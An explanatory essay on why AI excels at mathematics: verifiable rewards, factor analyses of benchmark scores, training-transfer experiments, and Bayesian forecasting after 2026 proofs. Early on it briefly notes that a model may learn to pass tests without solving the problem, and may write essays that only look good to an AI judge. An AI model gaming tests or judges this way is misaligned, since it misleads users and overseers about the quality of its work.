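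| **Written record** | Large, often with full arguments | Very large, including working code | Large, but patient records are private | Patchy, because companies keep secrets |
| **Goal** | Exact, once someone has stated the theorem | Exact for some parts, vague for many products | Patients weigh risks and benefits differently | Profit is measurable, but over what period? |

Software development is the work most similar to mathematics. A developer can make hundreds of copies of a program, ask a model to add the same feature to each, and see which versions pass the tests. Because the copies start out identical, any difference in the results must come from what the model did.

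Tests are weaker than proofs, however. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a model may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. For instance, a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes every test on the years 2001 to 2099 but gets 2100 wrong.

Formal verification can provide a stronger check. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools can check a program against a formal description of what it should do. On problems reserved for testing, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.539. On the training problems it reached 0.752, which suggests that some improvement was specific to those problems. The paper cautions that a higher reward does not by itself show that the model is better at verification.

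Medicine has many checks that can catch a mistake but cannot confirm that a decision is good. A program can reject a prescription that exceeds the maximum dose or combines two dangerous drugs, but a prescription that passes may still be wrong for the patient. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies how to train models with checks like these. A model trained this way can learn to avoid known mistakes. To learn which treatment works best, it also needs results from patients, and a doctor cannot give one patient 32 different treatments from the same starting point and compare the outcomes.

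A business can measure its profits, but they may take years to appear, and they depend on luck, competitors and the economy. Patel gives the example of trading in a market for a day. A model can't repeat that day thousands of times, because its own trades may change prices and the market will be different tomorrow. It can get some practice on historical prices, but they don't show how other traders would have reacted to the model's trades.

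### Is mathematics the new chess?

A computer can master chess without having general intelligence, although people have long treated success at chess and mathematics as steps toward it. According to Boston Review, the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon predicted in the late 1950s that computers would match human abilities in both fields within a decade. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, but it could do nothing except play chess.

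Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory, which he calls an amazing use of brute force that did not generalise to much else. More recently, Patel made a mistake like Hofstadter's. About three years before his 2026 conversation with Sanderson, Patel asked him whether an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson correctly answered that it would be one more benchmark.

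Moravec's paradox helps to explain these mistakes, because it implies that how hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's abilities to perceive and move. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because evolution has refined them over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it.

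Moravec's paradox makes it less surprising that an AI can prove great theorems and still struggle with physical work. But it doesn't explain why AI is better at proving theorems than at planning research projects, since both are abstract and recent in evolutionary terms. A better explanation is that proofs are easier to check than research plans, and easier to attempt many times.

Marcus's comparison also has a weakness, because Deep Blue only played chess, while Claude can write programs, design electronic devices and discuss poetry. Some methods from board games have also proved useful elsewhere. Hubert and colleagues based AlphaProof partly on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

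A better version of Marcus's argument is that Claude is general but its extraordinary ability at mathematics is not. Williams thinks AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still have trouble planning a wedding. Before the Riemann proof, Sanderson thought that how much a proof revealed about general ability would depend on how the AI found it. If the AI connected ideas from two fields it already knew, or worked through a very long argument, that would not suggest to Sanderson that it was about to master office work. If it invented a whole new theory, he would expect such intelligence to affect the rest of the economy. The proof was long, and according to Alpöge it combined two existing ideas in a new setting. Mathematicians may still find a new theory in it, but so far it looks more like the kinds of proof that Sanderson considered weak evidence of general ability.

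### Bubeck's case for general methods

The Decoder reports Sébastien Bubeck's opposing view, that mathematics trains an ability every generally intelligent system needs. A proof may require consistent reasoning for hours, days or years, and one mistake can ruin it. A system that can write long proofs must therefore be able to notice and correct its own mistakes. Bubeck hopes to carry this ability over to fields such as biology and materials science. He compares this to school, where students learn mathematics to think logically, although few will write proofs for a living.

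Bubeck is right that the training methods are not specific to mathematics. The same loop works with a computer program instead of a proof and tests instead of Lean. It is less clear that the resulting ability is general. GPT-6 Astra can check long arguments but did not detect its own mistake in Epoch's pilot experiment. It may be much better at detecting a flaw in a proof than in the design of an experiment. To find out how general the ability is, researchers would have to measure how much training on mathematics improves other skills.

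People have also corrected some of the models' mistakes. Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to solve a 42-year-old problem about a method for finding the minimum of a function. He had spent more than 40 hours on the problem without AI, then solved it with ChatGPT in twelve hours over three evenings. Ryu caught the model's mistakes and steered it toward promising ideas. But he did this before the great proofs of autumn 2026, so his experience is a poor guide to how much correction the newest models need.

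Progress within mathematics gives Bubeck's view some support. In an interview with Epoch AI in early 2026, Daniel Litt said models were strong at problems such as proving inequalities, where they could write code to explore examples and probably had plenty of training data. He found them much weaker in number theory and algebraic geometry. By the end of that year, AI had helped prove the most famous conjecture in number theory. A shortage of suitable data or code may therefore delay progress in a field without preventing it.

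Litt also said that mathematics wasn't special, because the main obstacle to automating any kind of work was that models couldn't do tasks that take a person months. But in 2026 AI helped prove a theorem that mathematicians had been unable to prove for 167 years, while still failing at freelance projects that take a professional a day or two, which suggests that task length was only part of the problem.

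### Galois and the hundred-year check

Automatic checking also has limits within mathematics. Sanderson and Patel discuss Évariste Galois, a French mathematician who died in 1832 and whose work helped to create group theory, the mathematics of symmetry.

The theory grew out of the search for a formula to solve equations whose highest power is x⁵. Mathematicians already had formulas for equations with powers up to x⁴, and around 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that these formulas depended on symmetry. For example, the four letters in ab + cd can be arranged in 24 ways, but the expression takes only three different forms: ab + cd, ac + bd and ad + bc. This makes it possible to reduce an equation with x⁴ to one with x³. For x⁵, Lagrange's approach required an expression in five letters with only three or four forms, and no such expression exists.

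Lagrange had found the right way to think about the problem but had not solved it. Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that there is no general formula for solving equations with x⁵. Galois then worked on a deeper theory for determining which particular equations can be solved by such a formula. The academy in Paris rejected his work, which was hard to follow and lacked complete proofs. Joseph Liouville published it in 1846, and Camille Jordan turned the ideas into something like modern group theory in 1870, a century after Lagrange. In the 1960s, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann used groups to predict quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons.

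A program that rewarded only complete proofs would have given Galois's manuscripts a zero, and it could not have scored Lagrange's suggestion that symmetry was the right thing to study. The human experts of the time did little better, so human grading would not have solved the problem either, and a reward that arrives a hundred years later is no use for training a model.

Sanderson suggests rewarding ideas that make explanations shorter, although he doesn't think this would be easy. With a library like Mathlib, a program could at least measure how much a new definition shortens existing proofs. This measure might have favoured group theory once there were many proofs about symmetry to shorten, but it could not have predicted quarks. It would also miss definitions that are valuable mainly because they raise new questions.

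The results of 2026 are consistent with this limit. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, said that mathematics was still not solved and that the company's Astra model was not building new branches of it.

### Where the same methods should work next

Yudkowsky's condition for these methods to work is a definite test, but the test must also be practical to repeat many thousands of times. Work that meets both conditions includes writing programs to an exact specification, designing computer chips, finding faster algorithms, breaking into computer systems, and some AI research, such as making training code run faster.

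AI should master the use of ordinary software next, because developers can build copies of websites that let it practice repeatedly. Chemistry, biology and materials science will probably take longer. Laboratory tests can often give a clear answer, such as whether a molecule binds to its target, but each test takes time and money. Accurate simulations and automated laboratories would help most.

The same methods should help much less with starting a company, managing people or choosing a treatment whose benefits appear decades later. Good writing is difficult for another reason. Patel worries that a model rewarded by an AI judge will learn to produce essays that have all the outward signs of quality but that nobody wants to read. AI may still improve at such work by imitating people, learning from better judges or transferring skills from mathematics. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) is one attempt to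 design useful rewards for tasks that have no exact answer.

Even tasks in the same office can differ in how well they suit these methods. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who said that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return. The tax return suits them better, because a program can check much of it against the law and the company's accounts, and a model can practise on the same accounts as often as necessary. A model can't restart a real negotiation in the same way, because the other side remembers the first offer.

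## Does mathematical skill in AI rise and fall with other skills?

In December 2025 Terence Tao doubted that current tools could reach anything like genuine artificial general intelligence, but thought that "artificial general cleverness" was becoming a reality. He defines this as the ability to solve many kinds of complex problems by improvised means. An AI might find an answer by luck, by brute force or with a trick from its training data, and strict checking would then remove its failures. Cleverness and intelligence go together to some extent in people, but Tao thinks they are "much more decoupled" in AI, which developers often optimise for cleverness.

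Tao has since become more enthusiastic about what AI can do in mathematics. In September 2024, he compared one of OpenAI's models to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", according to *Terence Tao*, an article Nicholson (2026) wrote for OpenAI. In March 2026, Tao called current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics. This is consistent with his post, because a tool can be very useful without being intelligent in his sense.

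Tao's claim is hard to test directly because it concerns how an AI gets its answers. It is easier to test whether AI models that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at other skills. If they don't, mathematics is orthogonal to those skills in the statistical sense. Tao could still be right if the skills do rise together, because a generally clever AI would also do well at many tasks.

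### A general factor in AI

Psychologists infer the general factor *g* from the way people's test scores vary together. Researchers have applied the same method, factor analysis, to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. In its simplest form, it assumes that

score = loading × general factor + remainder.

The score and the general factor are measured in standard deviations from the average, so an average model has 0 for both. The loading measures how closely a benchmark follows the general factor. The remainder is everything the general factor doesn't explain, such as luck or a special talent for that benchmark.

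Suppose mathematics has a loading of 0.9 and coding 0.8. A model whose general factor is 1 should score 0.9 in mathematics and 0.8 in coding. If it scores 1.3 in mathematics, its remainder is 0.4, so it is better at mathematics than its general ability predicts. The general factor accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in mathematics scores. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between mathematics and coding is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If mathematics had a loading of 0, this correlation would also be 0.

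Researchers estimate the loadings by finding the values that best reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) did this for 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Every loading was above 0.76, so the factor explained at least 58% of the variation in each benchmark.

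*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, used a similar method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. For 19 models and five benchmarks, this sum captured 90% of the variation, compared with typically 40–60% for people. Krakauer also cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variation among 591 models.

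Two of Krakauer's five benchmarks tested mathematics: GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of contest problems. The others tested general knowledge, programming and graduate-level science. All five had almost the same weight, and each correlated above 0.9 with the weighted sum. In this sample, the mathematics benchmarks were as good a guide to general ability as the other three.

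In a larger collection of benchmarks, mathematics tests varied more in how closely they tracked other skills. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed models with scores on at least eight benchmarks, and the first component captured about half the variation. Its weights included 0.30 for graduate-level science, 0.28 for a mock mathematics contest and 0.23 for a software engineering test. The easier tiers of FrontierMath had a weight of 0.25 and the hardest tier 0.19, the lowest of the 12 main benchmarks. That low weight may be because most models at the time could solve hardly any of the hardest tier's problems, so their scores differed little. Epoch also estimated many missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the benchmarks seem to agree more than they do.

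Epoch AI has also measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicted its rank on a benchmark in another category almost as well as on one in the same category.

### Newer and larger models

These correlations are partly a result of comparing old models with new ones. Across a whole school, children with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older and have had more lessons. Among children of the same age, the correlation nearly disappears. Similarly, a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything, even if the developers improved each skill separately.

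Epoch AI gives the example of METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete. Its results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Epoch AI says such wide gaps between models help explain the measure's high correlation with FrontierMath, although current models also differ from one another on both. Benchmarks that include only recent models tend to correlate less with each other.

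Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by fitting a straight line to the scores on each benchmark and measuring how far each model scored above or below it. If the line predicted a score of 50% on MATH for a model released in March 2024, a model from that month that scored 60% would count as 10 points better than expected. With this adjustment, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. Models that were unusually good at mathematics for their release date therefore still tended to be unusually good at other things. But there were only 19 models, all of them old by late 2026, and a straight line cannot remove the whole effect of time if progress was faster in some months than in others.

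Size has a similar effect. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 open models, most of them small by current standards, on six benchmarks. The general factor rose strongly and reliably with a model's number of parameters. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the general factor in such studies is largely a proxy for size. When Kearns used a statistical model that treated size separately, the dominant factor disappeared.

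Larger models are better at both mathematics and other tasks, so the two are correlated. But model size could explain the entire correlation, and mathematical skill may contribute nothing to the other tasks.

### Mathematical skill beyond general ability

Some models are better or worse at mathematics than their general ability predicts. Hardy and colleagues used the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark to estimate a separate mathematical factor, after accounting for a general factor. A tenfold increase in the number of parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 and the mathematical factor by only 0.13, though the second estimate was unreliable. The training a model received after pretraining predicted its mathematical factor more reliably than its size did, and models trained for chat tended to score lower. Developers may therefore be able to raise or lower a model's mathematical ability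 relative to its other abilities, though a study of existing models cannot prove that the training caused the difference.

Krakauer also looked at what remained after removing the first component. Contest mathematics correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school word problems correlated with programming at 0.53. School word problems and science correlated at −0.80. This suggests there may be no single mathematical skill for other skills to vary with.

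However, much of the apparent trade-off results from how the remainders are calculated. If five tests have equal weight in the first component, each model's five remainders must add up to zero, so a high remainder on one test means lower remainders on others. The average correlation between remainders would then be about −0.25 even if no skill came at the expense of another, and Krakauer found −0.24. The groups also changed quickly. The correlation between contest mathematics and science was 0.92 for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 0.13 for seven released in the following six months.

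Krakauer argues that the general factor is getting weaker as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the share of variation it explained fell from 92% in the first of these periods to 80% in the second and 64% in a third period. The last figure comes from only four models, far too few to establish a trend.

Epoch found a smaller second component in its own data, which it named "Claudiness" because Claude models scored highest on it. Models with high scores on this component did relatively well on tests in which an AI operates a computer or does office work, and relatively badly on vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. GPT-5 had the lowest score. The component was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

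Epoch's separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering measure such differences more directly. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model that scores 160 on the mathematics index and 155 overall does as well at mathematics as expected of a model that scores 160 overall. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude were better at software engineering than their overall scores predicted and worse at mathematics. But the gap in mathematics had almost closed by May 2026, when it was within one point for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

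These gaps are small compared with the progress all models have made. Epoch fixes the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in 2025, scores 150. GPT-6 Astra's scores for mathematics and software engineering differ by less than a third of that 20-point interval. But Epoch scales all the indexes to rise at the same overall pace, so they can't show whether AI as a whole has improved faster at mathematics than at software engineering.

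### A deep or a contingent factor?

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can improve a model only by raising that ability. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, but customers want models that can do everything, so developers do all the work. Both worlds would produce much the same benchmark scores. Training a model to be better at mathematics would help it with other tasks in the deep world, but not in the contingent one.

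Epoch considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, because developers would need less of that data if improving one skill improved all the others.

Another test is whether a benchmark that developers have not prepared for follows the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, a visual puzzle test that involved completing patterns of shapes. The models' scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their averages on standard benchmarks. This seems to support Tao, because psychologists consider such puzzles one of the best measures of human reasoning about new problems. But the models generally did better on puzzles written with letters and symbols,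 where the best of them matched or exceeded people, so the visual version may have measured visual perception more than reasoning. The correlation is also very uncertain because it comes from only ten models.

Ilić and Gignac reached a conclusion similar to Tao's. They found little evidence that the general factor in AI reflects an ability to reason about new problems, and suggested the name "artificial general achievement". The models they studied are now very old, and GPT-6 Astra has since succeeded at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which makes their conclusion less convincing for current AI.

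### Training on mathematics alone

Experiments can distinguish the two possibilities better than correlations can. Researchers train an existing model only on mathematics and measure how its other skills change. Because they compare the same model before and after training, differences in size or release date cannot explain the result.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) first compares more than 20 open models already trained to reason. It calculates a "transferability index" for each model by dividing its average percentage gain on other tasks by its average percentage gain in mathematics, then multiplying by 100. If a model's mathematics scores rose by 50% and its other scores by 10%, its index would be 20.

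They calculated one index for other kinds of reasoning, such as science and coding, and another for tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. In their detailed table, the second index was negative for all nine models trained to imitate worked solutions, which means these models had become worse at such tasks. It was positive for five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning and slightly negative for the sixth, DAPO-Qwen-32B.

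These models differed in size, starting point and training data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small model from Alibaba. They trained it in two ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. In the first, the model made 16 attempts at each problem and received a reward for right answers. In the second, it learned to imitate a larger model, Qwen3-32B, using only solutions that reached the right answer. The table shows percentage scores before and after each kind of training. The imitation scores are for the version with long reasoning.

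| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical exams | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Detecting false statements | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

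Reinforcement learning and imitation produced similar gains in contest mathematics. Reinforcement learning also improved every other skill in the table, though it had very little effect on instruction following. Imitation improved science and planning but made the model worse at the remaining skills.

One likely reason is that imitation changes a model more. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on its own attempts, but in imitation it has to write like a different model. Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. The word choices of the model trained by reinforcement learning differed from the original model's at 14 points in its email, counting word fragments as well as whole words. The model trained by imitation differed at 158 points, and many of its new words were ones like "Wait" and "Hmm", which are useful for working through a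 mathematics problem but not for writing a resignation email.

Some of the changes may reflect how the models presented their answers more than what they could do. The planning test was multiple choice, so the original model's 10.7% was probably worse than guessing. Both kinds of training raised this score to more than 65%, perhaps mainly by teaching the model to finish with an answer in the expected form. The drop from 35.7% to 2.3% in detecting false statements is also suspicious, because a model that knew nothing could do much better by guessing. The model may have kept reasoning without giving a clear answer, which would still be a serious fault but would not mean it had lost the ability to tell true from false.

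### Experiments in 2026

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked whether other training would work as well as mathematics. They mostly used Qwen3-4B-Base, an even smaller model. They trained one copy on 5,000 contest problems and rewarded right answers. They trained another, without giving it any right answers, on 5,000 open-ended requests like those a user might type into a chatbot, and gave higher rewards to responses that a separate model predicted people would like.

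| Test | Before | Mathematics training | Chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Harder contest mathematics (AIME 2024–26) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training greatly improved programming and somewhat improved conversation. But chat training improved programming about as much and conversation much more. It was also almost as good for mathematics, falling clearly behind only on the hardest contest problems. So, at least in this small model, mathematics training was no better than chat training at improving other skills.

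The gains in mathematics came mainly from better reasoning, not better presentation. On MATH500, mathematics training reduced reasoning mistakes from 26.6% of answers to 19.6%, while correct solutions with a badly formatted answer made up at most 1.8%. Yin and colleagues did not report this breakdown for programming or conversation.

Most of the improvement in mathematics and programming came from the first 1,000 problems or requests. A model can hardly learn to program from 1,000 contest problems, so it had probably learned most of what it needed during pretraining. Training on either problems or requests may then have taught it to use this knowledge more carefully.

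Imitation worked badly here too. After a third copy of the model learned from 5,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems, its score fell to 65.8% on MATH500 and from 43.4% to 10.1% in graduate-level science.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) offers stronger support for mathematics as a starting point. It trained separate models on mathematics, coding, database queries and general reasoning, then tested each on the other three fields. It calculated each model's guaranteed minimum accuracy, not its actual accuracy. Only training on mathematics raised the guarantee in all the other fields, including by 25.9 points in general reasoning. Mathematics was also the hardest field to improve by training on another, and training on database queries lowered its guarantee by 4 points.

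Other experiments had negative results. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that training only on mathematics improved performance on logic puzzles by 13.35% but reduced coding performance by 3.23%. *When Domains Interact* (2026), by contrast, found that training Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics or other subjects hardly changed its performance on logic tests and puzzles unless the training included problems of that kind. Training on other subjects did help somewhat with science.

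The way researchers test a model may explain some of these disagreements. In *When Domains Interact*, training on science raised the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 9.6% to 36.9%. Yin and colleagues also used a version of GPQA and measured 43.4% for the same base model before any training. A model can therefore score lower after a large apparent improvement in one experiment than it did before training in another.

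The most important disagreement is about coding, because it is the skill closest to mathematics. Huan and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both found large gains, while the survey reports a small loss. It seems likely that reinforcement learning on mathematics often helps with coding, but that the effect depends on the model and what it could already do.

### Correlation, cause and orthogonality

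Models that are better at mathematics tend to be better at other tasks, and in training experiments, making a model better at mathematics often improved its other skills too. Both findings count against statistical orthogonality. But the effect seen in the experiments probably explains only a small part of the correlations across models. Chat training improved mathematics about as much as mathematics training did, so the cause need not be mathematics. The main causes are more likely to be model size and initial training on enormous amounts of text, because they affect every skill at once.

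We therefore probably live somewhere between Epoch's deep and contingent worlds. Some training improves many skills together, as the deep world would predict, but logic puzzles may need separate practice. The experiments with imitation are the clearest evidence for the decoupling Tao describes. Huan and colleagues raised a model's score in contest mathematics from 13% to 52%, while its score for following instructions fell from 69% to 42%. It's hard to imagine the same lessons having both effects on a human student.

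Leading developers train their models on many kinds of tasks and would notice such a loss before releasing a model. The experiments also used models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters, most of which had not yet learned to follow instructions reliably. A model like GPT-6 Astra already does, so it may have less to gain from more training in mathematics. But a larger model might be better at applying what it learns in one field to another. Nobody has published a comparison of two leading models that differ only in whether they trained on mathematics.

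AI can also be much better at mathematics than at other work even when scores in the two are strongly correlated. Suppose three models score 60%, 80% and 100% in mathematics, and 10%, 15% and 20% in office work. The correlation is perfect, but even the best model fails at most of the office work. Mathematical and general ability can likewise rise together while AI proves great theorems but fails at much freelance work. Factor analysis compares models with each other, so it cannot detect a weakness that all of them share.

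The correlation may also become harder to measure. Once all the leading models do as well as GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, their scores will differ too little to show a correlation with other skills. A low correlation would then reflect the limits of the test more than the relationship between mathematical and other skills in AI.

Even a strong correlation allows exceptions, so it can't rule out orthogonality in the strict sense. If mathematics and coding scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7, about one in six models one standard deviation above average in mathematics would be below average in coding.

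## What should a forecaster conclude from a mathematical breakthrough?

Mathematical and general ability in AI tend to rise together, so a mathematical breakthrough is some reason to expect AGI sooner. Bayesian updating, the standard method of revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a forecast should change.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within five years. She can picture this as 1,000 equally likely futures, with AGI arriving within five years in 200 of them and later or never in the other 800. Suppose also that AI makes a certain mathematical breakthrough this year in 60% of the 200, or 120 futures, and in 30% of the 800, or 240 futures. If the breakthrough happens, she can rule out every future without it, which leaves 360. AGI arrives within five years in 120 of those, so her probability should rise from 20%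 to 33%. If the breakthrough happened in only 6% of the 800, or 48 futures, her probability should rise to 120 out of 168, or 71%.

In the first case, the breakthrough is twice as likely when AGI is near as when it is not. In the second, it is ten times as likely. Multiplying the forecaster's original odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives the updated odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so a ratio of two gives 2 to 4 (33%) and a ratio of ten gives 10 to 4 (71%). A ratio of one leaves the forecast at 20%.

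People who disagree about what the Riemann proof means for AGI mostly disagree about how many times more likely the proof would be if AGI were near than if it were not. This ratio is easy to confuse with surprise. If the proof had a 2% chance when AGI was near and a 1% chance otherwise, it would astonish the forecaster but raise her probability that AGI is near only from 20% to 33%.

Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. Four breakthroughs with a ratio of two each would have a combined ratio of 16 and raise a probability of 20% to 80%, but only if each were as informative as the first. The successes of 2026 had common causes, such as better models and more computing power. Anyone who revised a forecast after the Navier–Stokes proof should have revised it less after the Riemann proof, because by then a second great theorem was more likely whether or not AGI was near.

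### Olympiad gold

Few people say before a breakthrough what they will conclude from it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, did so in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. By transformative AI, he meant AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This update roughly doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3.

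AI reached a gold-medal score in July 2025, and a comment beneath the post says that Christiano confirmed the result. His 8% forecast had underestimated AI. Yudkowsky's 16% was closer, but still meant odds of about five to one against. Christiano had warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. His ratio has held up better than his 8%, since the gold-medal score came well before AGI. Three months after that score, the best AI still failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

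In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a bettor named Kelvin predicted that once AI could beat humans at mathematics, people would no longer be better at anything else fundamental. One reader replied that an AI could probably become extremely good at mathematics and remain incompetent at most real tasks, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero was. Another observed that skills that seem to require general intelligence in people have often turned out not to require it in machines. Both readers underestimated the breadth of the models that won gold, which could also write programs and converse, but they were right that a lot of other work would remain after a medal.

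When Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson whether an AI with olympiad gold would simply be AGI, his question contained the same mistake as Kelvin's prediction. Sanderson pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026 that people who ask such questions assume the same obstacles hold AI back in mathematics and in office work. Students and machines can both train for many olympiad problems, even those that seem to require creativity. Sanderson says AI would have won gold in 2024 if that year's contest had contained fewer problems about counting and arrangement and more geometry problems, which AI solved almost by brute force. Whether AI passed this supposed test of general intelligence in 2024 therefore depended on which problems the organisers chose.

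### A survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals by about 2045, and an even chance of being able to solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list by about 2050. It also gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047.

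The two mathematical forecast dates were about 19 and 24 years too late. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician wrote that OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture would have deserved acceptance "without any hesitation" by the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals, if a human had submitted it. The Navier–Stokes proof followed in September.

The order of the dates was a worse mistake for anyone trying to predict AGI. The researchers expected a Millennium problem to be solved about three years after machines could outperform people at every task. A reader who trusted this order would have concluded in September 2026 that such machines probably existed already, even though the best AI still failed at most freelance projects.

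Perhaps few of the researchers believed in this order themselves, because the two dates came largely from different people. Each mathematical question went to only about 250 people, while 1,714 answered the question about every task. The answers also depended heavily on the wording. The combined answers implied an even chance of human-level AI in 34 years when Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was by certain years, but in 17 years when they asked by what year it would reach certain probabilities. Asking about the automation of every occupation instead of every task moved the date from 2047 to 2116.

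Survey respondents also named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last machines could take over. The most common kind of answer was a job in computing or mathematics. This suggests that many AI researchers, like Kelvin, expected mathematics to be one of the last human strengths that machines would match.

### Predicting the Riemann proof

In the summer of 2026, forecasters were still predicting dates that were far too late. In July, the Metaculus community forecast for when somebody would resolve the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s, and a week before Alpöge's announcement it was 2035. Mowshowitz warns that these dates are slightly unfair to the forecasters, because many don't keep their predictions up to date. But he thinks even up-to-date predictions would not have been anywhere near 2026.

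Experts' forecasts were no better. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before the announcement. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

The AI model Claude was also wrong about AI progress. When asked how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and added that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence. People are more likely to ask about a proof in the next 40 days if they have heard that one may exist.

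Some forecasters may have overreacted after the proof. On one prediction market, the chance that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week, which implies a likelihood ratio of at least 19. The Riemann proof was not the only reason, since news of the VP≠VNP proofs came the same week. Mowshowitz thinks 5% had been too low but calls the rise an overreaction.

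Most of these forecasters either put mathematical breakthroughs too far in the future or expected too much else to arrive with them. The first mistake is a reason to distrust late dates for other kinds of AI progress, and the second is a reason to use a lower ratio.

### The warning sign that people named in advance

Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann proof deserves a much higher ratio than olympiad gold, partly because of selection effects. If a company tries 5,000 open problems and announces that it has solved 500, those may have been the easiest tenth. Yudkowsky says that after the results of September and October, one could still reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easier for it. It is harder to say this about a problem that people had named decades earlier as the warning sign.

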